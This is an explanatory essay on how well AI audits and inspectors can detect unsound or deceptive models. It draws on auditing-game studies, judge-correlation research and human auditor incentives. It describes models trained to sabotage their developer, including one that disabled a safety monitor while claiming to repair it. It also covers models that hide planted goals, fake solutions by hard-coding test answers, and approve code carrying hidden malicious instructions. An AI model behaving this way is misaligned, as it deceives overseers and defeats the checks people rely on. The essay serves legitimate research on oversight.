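Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator, by checking whether the tools' output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well in this test often failed to improve the investigations. The team calls this the tool-to-agent gap.

One cause was that the investigator underused its tools. In two thirds of the runs with unaided text completion, it never used the tool. When it had prefilling, it often made the target begin with words the target would probably have produced anyway.

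Tools could also distract the investigator. Petri's standard scenarios are mostly about sabotage, so investigators that read Petri's summaries spent time on ideas such as self-preservation. They questioned the target model only about a third as often as investigators without the summaries. With the summaries, investigators found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Honesty steering was worse, because it made models admit to faults they didn't have.

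Even relevant evidence didn't always lead the investigator to the right guess. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Features helped more with a document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation. They pointed to AI governance, so the investigator asked about policy and succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. Activation oracles raised this to 14, and two of the black-box tools with a helper raised it to 15.

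The investigator was a small model with a limited budget, so a stronger one might use the same tools better.

Another approach is to have the target model generate a description of its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one small set of added weights on hundreds of models with known behaviours. With these weights attached, a model generates a description of what it learned in training. An investigator with this tool succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs. The paper compares this with 53% for the next-best tool, but the current AuditBench paper lists 58.0% for its best tool, so the lead is about one point.

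With the adapter, a copy of the reward-model pleaser also gave answers that revealed 16 of its 52 behaviours, but not the objective behind them. Similarly, if B had a list of deals that A's agent handles badly but not the reason, B couldn't tell which other deals are at risk. *WaXup* (2026), a follow-up to this work, found that an adapter of this type quickly memorises the models it trains on.

### Why white-box tools did better on easier models

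Models trained on many documents describing their own behaviour may carry traces of that training that are easy to detect. Training a model intensively on one behaviour can make related concepts active even when the prompt has nothing to do with them. An inspector then only has to look for active concepts that are unrelated to the prompt.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined how much such traces depend on the training method. They planted three harmless quirks in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often with every method. Even so, the ability of white-box tools to detect a quirk varied widely.

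The most realistic method put the quirk in the data for one of the model's original training stages instead of adding it afterwards. Models trained this way were usually among the two hardest for activation oracles to read. Oracles also identified the quirk only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's output, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained quirks are easier to detect partly because the training data has an unnatural style. The models have only about a billion weights, so larger ones may differ. But if A's agent gradually learned to break agreements while training to make profitable trades, it may be more like the models that were hard to read.

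In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested white-box tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 replies. The function's misleading parameter names, "max" and "min", had caused the error, which appeared in only 1 of 30 replies after the team renamed them "a" and "b".

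The team collected many such experiments and had Claude Opus 4.8 estimate, from the original conversation, the probability that each edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. In some trials, it could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of the two models tested. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

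The tools' output usually included both the concept the edit changed and the behaviour. But when the edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. For A's agent, a tool might list "high profit" and "late delivery" as active concepts without showing whether a high enough profit would make the agent deliver late.

Karvonen and colleagues think tools that succeed in auditing games failed here because a planted secret can show up as a concept missing from the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt. Their test only let the tools read activations, because an agent that could change the prompt or the activations could more or less run the experiment instead of predicting its result. Tools that intervene might therefore do better.

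These results don't establish that black-box tools would work on a deceptive agent. *Pando* (2026) trained 720 models to make decisions by randomly chosen rules and to explain those rules truthfully, falsely or not at all. Black-box prompting matched or beat every white-box method when the explanations were truthful. An unsound trading agent may not explain its rules truthfully, though most of the white-box methods failed on these models too.

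### Audits of models before release

Anthropic already uses some of these agents to audit its own models. The agent that holds hundreds of conversations contributed to the published assessment of Claude 4. Anthropic also uses interpretability tools in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Karvonen and colleagues, it used them in the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 to investigate questions such as whether a model recognises a test without saying so. Nobody knows the right answers to these questions, and Anthropic hedges most of the findings.

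Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and included two harmless models for comparison. Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. He identified all five models correctly, putting the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the harmless models.

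Petri's overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but the overall reports left out the evidence for the other two. Average scores didn't reveal them either, because even the harmless models misbehaved fairly often. The auditor found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. If B relies on a similar audit, it should ask for the highest-scoring conversations as well as the verdict.

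This was also a fairly easy test. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide from an audit, and some of their actions were blatant, such as disabling a safety monitor while claiming to repair it. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch.

### What a clean result is worth

If an inspector finds a deal on which A's agent breaks its promise, B can check the finding by offering the agent the same deal and seeing whether it breaks the promise. The inspector's error rate on other agents then matters little.

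When the inspector finds nothing, B has no such example to check. The agent may be sound, or the search may have missed a fault. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that black-box methods can only show that failures exist, by finding inputs that cause them, while a thorough understanding of a model's computations would also provide evidence that there are none. Current white-box tools fall well short of that understanding.

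The value of a clean result depends on c, the share of unsound agents that the search exposes. As in the circuit example, the inspector passes 95% of all other agents, sound or not, so the 95% cancels out of Bayes' rule:

P(sound | nothing found) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7(1 − c))

The table uses success rates from the auditing games as estimates of c.

| Search | Success rate | B's belief after a clean result |
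|---|---|---|
| Investigator in the reward-model game, one run | 13% | 0.33 |
| The same investigator, many runs pooled | 42% | 0.42 |
| AuditBench, chatting only | 35.5% | 0.40 |
| AuditBench, best tool, all models | 58.0% | 0.51 |
| Same tool, transcript-trained models | 31% | 0.38 |
| Same tool, document-trained models with weaker concealment | 86.6% | 0.76 |

On average, the best tool on AuditBench raises B's belief just above its cut-off of 0.5. But B's decision depends on which of the benchmark's models A's agent most resembles, and B can't easily find that out.

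The success rates may also overstate the AuditBench investigator's ability. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the rates don't measure how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. It makes ten guesses about each model, and at most a few can be right. An inspector would have to test each guess before failing A's agent, and might reject the correct one.

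Rare faults are as much of a problem here as they were for descriptions of features. If A's agent breaks its promise on one deal in 10,000, an inspector that tried 2,100 random deals, the number of conversations in the sabotage audit, would see no breach 81% of the time (0.9999²¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.81).

### How much assurance to expect

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability will eventually make it reasonable to trust an audit that finds nothing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that it could become something like a brain scan for AI, one with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He was optimistic partly because several of the four human teams in the game had succeeded, some with the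 help of interpretability tools.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued against this kind of hope in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025). His main objection is that it is very hard to prove a network isn't deceptive with tools that explain only part of it, because the deception could be in the rest. He doesn't think black-box methods will be highly reliable for advanced systems either. He still favours interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards that together might catch what each would miss alone.

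Nanda's and Amodei's later statements are closer to each other. In December 2025 Nanda's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, towards methods that are useful on tasks with measurable results. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) still gives interpretability a central role, but alongside careful training, monitoring and legislation.

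The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Nanda's caution. White-box tools helped little on the harder AuditBench models and didn't help predict natural behaviours. But Amodei's target date hasn't passed, and tools that trace causes through a network could do better than those that only read activations.

B may not need the reliability that Amodei hopes for, because a search that exposes 57% of unsound agents is enough at the stakes assumed so far. If B would lose 90 from a breach instead of 10, B would need a belief of at least 0.9 that the agent is sound, and the search would have to expose about 95% of unsound agents.

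## Errors that inspectors share with the inspected network and with each other

If one inspector doesn't give company B enough assurance, B can hire several and rely on A's trading agent only if all of them pass it. How much this helps depends on whether the inspectors wrongly pass the same agents.

Suppose B hires five inspectors, each of which passes 95% of sound policies and 20% of unsound ones. If their errors are independent, all five pass an unsound policy 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0003) and a sound one 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). After five passes, B's belief that the policy is sound is

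(0.3 × 0.774) / (0.3 × 0.774 + 0.7 × 0.0003) ≈ 0.999

Now suppose that 5% of unsound policies fall in a shared blind spot, a class of faults that all five inspectors miss for the same reason. Each inspector still misses 20% of unsound policies overall (the 5% in the blind spot and 15.8% of the rest), so a test of any one of them would look the same as before. But the five together now miss about 5%, and B's belief is

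(0.3 × 0.774) / (0.3 × 0.774 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.87

| Inspectors, all of which pass the agent | B's belief, independent errors | B's belief, 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.87 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.84 |

With the blind spot, B gains almost nothing after the third inspector. By the tenth its belief has fallen, because sound agents sometimes fail an inspection by mistake and agents in the blind spot never fail. A belief of 0.87 is enough at the original stakes. But if B would lose 90 from a breach, it needs a belief of 0.9, and no number of these inspectors can raise it that high.

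### Why models make the same mistakes

Two networks can make the same mistake without any contact or intent to deceive. Developers train language models on overlapping collections of text, use similar methods to turn them into assistants, and often start from the same base model. If much of that text treats goods as delivered once they leave the warehouse, A's agent might ship goods on Friday that it had promised to deliver that day, and count the promise as kept. An inspector that learned the same usage could see this and report no breach.

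In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. They used multiple-choice answers from 71 models on the public leaderboard HELM and 349 on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. This happened 60% of the time on HELM and 42% on the Hugging Face leaderboard, compared with 33% and 13% if wrong answers were chosen at random. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others and would attract people too.

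Pairs from the same company agreed more, as did pairs with the same architecture. On HELM, a shared company added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement, while raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation added more than 5. So B can't expect much independence just by buying its inspectors from different companies, and the more accurate they are, the more alike their remaining errors will probably be. One pair on HELM, from Google and another company, Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

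Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure of similarity that corrects for this. The measure has the same formula as Cohen's kappa, which Khan and colleagues used to check HYVE's judges.

Here, observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer if each picks an option at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Suppose each model gives the right answer an average probability of 0.8, and every question has five options. Independent models would agree on the right answer 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the time and on one of the four wrong ones 0.2 × 0.2 × ¼ = 0.01 of the time, so chance agreement is 0.65. If the observed agreement is 0.79, the similarity is (0.79 −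 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.4, compared with 0 for independent models.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar errors. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and models with an unusual architecture weren't a clear exception to it.

They also tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Thirty-nine models answered questions in their own words, and nine LLM judges marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them (average correlation 0.84). Similar models are often also more accurate, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after they controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and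 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model was less accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (41%, compared with 51% for Llama).

Kim and colleagues describe how a judge that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer correct when another model gives it, and so will overrate models that share its errors. The inspector that treats goods leaving the warehouse as a delivery makes this kind of mistake.

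These tests involved general knowledge and reasoning, not networks' internals. When an inspector switches off a component and measures the result, the measurement comes from the network and doesn't depend on the inspector's assumptions. But the inspector still has to decide which deals to try and what counts as a breach, and a shared assumption could distort those choices. Both studies report correlations, so they don't establish why the errors are alike. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), errors stayed correlated even between LLM judges and a different kind of grading model. The paper lists overly literal reading, unstated conventions, shared training and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, but its data can't separate them.

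### What a panel of models is worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people, and each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, or 5.1%, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. This is close to the example with five inspectors, although some pairs were ambiguous and the majority view may not have been the only reasonable one.

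Kohli also calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the formula is

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges can never raise the number above 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6. On the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, only slightly more, so ambiguity is not the main reason the number is low. By a rough estimate, ten people would count as 4 to 6 independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike, and each of the three most correlated pairs of models combined models from two different companies.

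The frontier models of 2026 still share many of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two replies 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three models provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

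B can't work out the size of a blind spot from such correlations. Suppose two panels of three inspectors each examine 100 unsound policies, and every inspector misses 20. In the first panel, all three miss the same 10, and each misses another 10 that the others catch. In the second, each pair misses a different 10, and no policy gets past all three. Every pair has 10 misses in common in both panels, but the whole panel misses 10 policies in the first and none in the second. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) mentions a general proof of this point. To learn how often its whole panel fails, B would have to count the joint failures on agents already known to be unsound.

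### Judges that prefer their own output

An inspector built from the same model as A's agent raises a further problem, because language models tend to favour their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then choose the better of two summaries, one of them their own. The models chose their own more often than a fair judge would. GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained the two weaker models to recognise their own work, the models' preference for it grew in proportion to their ability to recognise it. The researchers think that recognition causes the preference, but note that a correlation can't prove this.

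A judge may favor text simply because it is familiar. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models on answers that the judges hadn't written. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other judges. A family's text was also more predictable to its own judge, which gave each token about twice the probability on average. Accounting for predictability reduced the same-family advantage by 61%.

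If familiarity is the cause, hiding the author's name won't help much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), telling the judges who had written each medical answer made their self-preference about 8% weaker. But *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test with three frontier models as judges, found no strong tendency for them to favour models from their own families.

A model's preference for its own answers can also be justified. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this on questions with checkable answers, using pairs in which exactly one answer was right. On a set of mathematics problems, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was right about 97% of the time. Its own answer was seldom the wrong one, but when it was, the model still preferred it 86% of the time. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this harmful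 part of the bias.

For B, the 86% matters more than the 97%, because B is paying to find the cases where A's agent is wrong. An inspector related to that agent could have an excellent overall record and still agree with it in most of those cases.

All of these judges compared pieces of writing. Auditing agents that read a model's conversations do something similar, but an inspector that studies features and circuits may never see the model's prose. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) came closer to an inspection by asking ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions. Models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one setting, this bias made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that carried out malicious instructions hidden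 in the files.

Just telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The bias was strongest when the model had generated the action moments before, and much weaker or absent for actions by other models or people. Khullar and colleagues point out that developers usually test monitors on fixed examples, which makes a self-monitoring system look better than it is. So B shouldn't accept a report that A's agent writes about itself at the end of a negotiation. Giving the record to a separate copy in a new conversation should remove much of this bias, but not the errors the copy shares with the agent.

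### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An inspector could also pick up a fault from the agent during its own training. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered that one model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. A teacher model gets an instruction such as "You love owls" and continues lists of numbers, with replies like "654, 823, 571". The experimenters discard anything that isn't a number and train a student on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never sees the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

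*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains how this can happen. Treat each model's weights as a point. The teacher sits a short distance ε from the base model in some direction d (of length 1), which represents its love of owls. Training on the teacher's numbers moves the student from the base model by a small step s. The student's squared distance from the teacher then changes by

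‖s‖² − 2ε(s · d)

If the student's update points even partly in the direction from the base model to the teacher, a small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher. With two weights, suppose the base model is at (0, 0), the teacher is at (1, 0), and the student moves from the base model to (0.1, 0.3). Most of that movement is unrelated to owls, but the squared distance to the teacher still falls from 1 to 0.9² + 0.3² = 0.90. The argument requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights, because the same direction would have a different effect in a network with different weights.

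The evidence mostly fits this account, though a common base is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with small language models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the animal than any student in the control group, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, 19% of students beat every control, and their median gain was 0.8 points.

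Transfer also depends on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favored cats. A student named the cat 3% of the time when training could adjust all its weights, and 87% of the time when it could adjust only a very small adapter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had argued that the effect depends on such adapters. Feng and colleagues conclude instead that any restraint on training strengthens the effect, and that training all the weights needs far more data to produce it. Tang and colleagues also found transfer without adapters.

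A student can also pick up a teacher's preferences from scores, without training on the teacher's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), the student wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge that preferred a certain animal scored them. The judge was usually a version of the student's own base model. Training on only these scores shifted the student slightly towards the judge's animal in 17 of the 46 usable versions of the experiment. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. If A trains its agent on scores from a relative of B's inspector, the agent and the inspector could therefore grow more alike without anyone planning it.

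Some inspectors meet the conditions for subliminal learning almost exactly. An Activation Oracle starts as a copy of its target, and one proposal for improving these oracles is to train them on text the target has written. If the target is A's finished agent, the oracle might acquire some of the agent's dispositions from text that would look normal to any reader.

An inspector that takes on a preference from its teacher isn't necessarily a bad inspector. The experiments show that a student can acquire a teacher's preference, but they don't test whether the student becomes worse at noticing that preference in others. A model that has come to love owls might still correctly report that another model loves them. A disposition to break agreements would be more worrying if it also changed what the inspector regards as a breach.

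These routes matter more as models do more of the work of building their successors and the tools that study them. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude was leading about a quarter of its AI research and development.

### The case for a related inspector

B could try to avoid these shared errors by choosing inspectors as unlike A's agent as possible, but would probably lose accuracy. Li and colleagues found that copies and close relatives of a network explained it better than other models did. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Researchers extracted the internal direction for a trait from one model and used it to help predict text written by a model with that trait, which worked most reliably on text from the same model. Some of what a network's activations mean seems to be specific to that network, and an unrelated inspector may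 miss it.

Capable inspectors are worth having even if they resemble one another. Chen and colleagues found that models that solve problems better also judge other models' answers better. When Hossain and colleagues added eight weaker or older models to their three frontier judges, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.4 to 3.8, but the accuracy of the majority vote fell from 93.3% to 91.5%. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, accuracy rose instead, from 68.0% to 71.3%.

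B declines after a single failure rather than going by majority vote, so a weaker inspector can't outvote a better one. It can only catch something the other missed or reject a sound agent by mistake.

Suppose B can afford two inspectors, each of which passes 95% of sound policies. One option is to hire two close relatives of A's agent, each with a miss rate of 10%. If their errors are as strongly correlated as those of the three frontier judges (0.56), both miss an unsound policy with probability

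0.1 × 0.1 + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.060

and two passes raise B's belief to 0.86. Alternatively, B can hire one relative and an outsider with a miss rate of 20%. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and weaker open ones. At that level, the two miss the same policy with probability

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.07 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.028

and B's belief after two passes is 0.93. The outsider misses twice as many unsound policies as the second relative would, but it is the better choice, and at the higher stakes it makes the difference between declining the deal and accepting it. Both correlations come from judges that compared written replies, so they could be quite different for inspectors that examine the same network.

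## How the committer could influence the inspection

The errors described so far can occur without interference, but company A has a reason to interfere. With B's belief at 0.3, an unsound trading agent can get the deal only by passing an inspection, and A controls much of what the inspection depends on.

| Part of the inspection | Who controls it if A commissions the inspection | Who controls it if B does |
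|---|---|---|
| Choice of inspector and test | A | B |
| Payment | A | B |
| Access to the network, its records and A's staff | A | A, within terms it agrees with B |
| Tools and data | Mostly A | The inspector brings tools, but A supplies the data |
| Text that the inspector reads | A's agent | A's agent |
| The agent's training | A | A |

If B hires its own inspector, it takes over the choice and the payment, but A keeps a hand in everything else.

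### Choosing a favourable test

Suppose that A may choose any inspector, but B knows how accurate that inspector is and A has to report the result honestly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that these rules don't protect B much. Its example is a prosecutor who decides which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 and convicts if it reaches 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. A is in the same position as the prosecutor, and B happens to have the same initial probability and threshold as the judge.

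A's best test passes every sound policy and 3/7 of unsound ones. Of 1,000 agents, all 300 sound ones pass, and so do 300 of the 700 unsound ones:

P(sound | pass) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

Sixty percent of agents pass. A pass raises B's belief to 0.5, which is just enough for B to rely on the agent, and a fail lowers it to 0. A can't get B to rely on more than 60% of agents, because B's beliefs after the inspection must average to its prior of 0.3. Here, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If B relied on more agents, with a belief of at least 0.5 each time, the average would be above 0.3.

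| Inspection | Sound policies passed | Unsound policies passed | How often A gets the deal | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0% | 0 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 30% | 3.00 |
| The inspector B assumed at the start | 95% | 20% | 42.5% | 1.45 |
| A's best choice | 100% | 43% | 60% | 0 |

B isn't being fooled here. It knows that A picked the test to get the deal as often as possible, and its belief of 0.5 after a pass is correct. But the inspection has become worthless to B, because A has taken the whole benefit. (At exactly 0.5, B doesn't care either way, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that it then does what A prefers. A could choose a test that misses 42% of unsound policies instead, which would leave B an average gain of 0.06.)

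A can choose such a lenient test only because B accepts the deal at 0.5. If B could bind itself to accept only at 0.8, A's best test would miss about 11% of unsound policies, and the inspection would be worth 2.25 to B. But B would then have to turn down deals it would gain from, so its threat to refuse them has the same credibility problem as A's promise.

The example also assumes that A knows no more about its agent than B does. If A knows that the agent is sound, it loses nothing by choosing a stricter test, as long as that test still passes every sound policy. B could therefore take a lenient choice as a warning, but only if B knows how lenient the test is. On AuditBench, the same tool did far better on some kinds of model than on others, so A could quote a figure that is accurate for other kinds of model but doesn't apply to its own agent.

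### Showing only the passes

The law requires Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor to report the full outcome of the investigation. Without such a rule, A could hire inspectors until one gave a pass, then show B only that result. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* warns that companies may "opinion-shop" for lax evaluations in this way, and that auditors may then compete by becoming less rigorous.

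Shopping around works even if every inspector is honest. Take three inspectors that each pass 95% of sound policies and 20% of unsound ones, with independent errors. At least one of them passes a sound policy almost always, and an unsound one with probability 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49. If A shows B any pass it gets, then

P(sound | at least one pass) ≈ 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.49) ≈ 0.47

B should decline. But if B sees one report and thinks A hired one inspector, its belief is 0.67, so it accepts and loses about 0.65 per deal on average. A could get the same result by showing one inspector several versions of an unsound agent, if the inspector's errors on those versions were as independent as the errors of different inspectors. Similar inspectors tend to return the same verdict, so shared errors would make shopping among inspectors less useful to A, just as they make a panel less useful to B.

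### Paying the inspector

The firm that sells an AI inspector has a financial stake in its verdicts, even though the inspector itself does not. The firm decides how the inspector is trained and how much evidence is required to fail an agent. If its customers are committers, it has a reason to make the inspector lenient, because a reputation for failing agents could reduce sales.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested how much this matters for human auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, which each plant hires and pays a private firm to carry out. As safeguards, audit teams need a new certificate every two years, a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can disqualify anyone who files false reports.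 Even so, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, when a proper audit of a textile plant (the most common kind) cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

Working with the regulator, the researchers put a random half of 473 plants on a different system for two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
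- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but 59% of plants exceeded it in back-checks. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

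The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms signing up. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

These results imply that auditors missed about 65% of violations under the old system (28.8 of every 44.3) and about 14% under the new one (5.4 of every 38.5), assuming they rarely reported a violation where there was none. Suppose an inspector of trading agents had the same miss rates and passed 95% of sound policies. A pass would raise B's belief to only 0.39 at the old rate, which is too low for B to rely on, and to 0.74 at the new rate.

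Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. They also expect the changes to depend on one another. For example, back-checks are a weak incentive if a plant can still choose its auditor, because lenient auditors still win customers. Pollution is also easier to check than a promise, because a second team can measure the same chimney, whereas no instrument measures whether a trading agent is sound.

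Auditors in other industries respond to similar pressures. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that car owners who can choose their inspector pick lenient ones, and that emissions testing centres with more services to sell are more likely to pass cars that don't meet the standard. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that monitors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before. But the evidence for forcing clients to change auditors regularly is mixed, because an auditor who stays also gets to know the client better. Familiarity with A's networks might likewise make an inspector of A's agent both more accurate and more lenient. Raji and colleagues conclude that a regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditor, or that a central fund should pay.

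### Who chose and paid AI auditors in 2026

The leading AI companies did neither in the arrangements they announced in 2026. No law required those arrangements, and they cover a company's models and safety practices in general, but inspections of trading agents could well begin on similar terms.

In September several companies signed a voluntary White House accord, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also chose SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. One of its criteria is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

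Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, but is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators published an open letter against embedding evaluators who have other significant business with the company they evaluate. The evidence from car testing and financial auditing suggests they are right to worry.

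OpenAI followed in November, signing agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors good choices but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

An evaluator can also depend on a company without being paid by it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These ties don't show that any of METR's findings are wrong. A company's power to end the arrangement is probably the larger problem, because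 an evaluator that wants the arrangement to continue has a reason to be careful about what it publishes.

### Access, tools and data

A can also limit what an inspector sees. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* distinguishes black-box and white-box access from "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, code and the developer's own test results. In Anthropic's auditing game, the only human team without the training data was the only one to fail. A could therefore appear generous by giving an inspector full access to its weights while withholding the material the inspector needs most.

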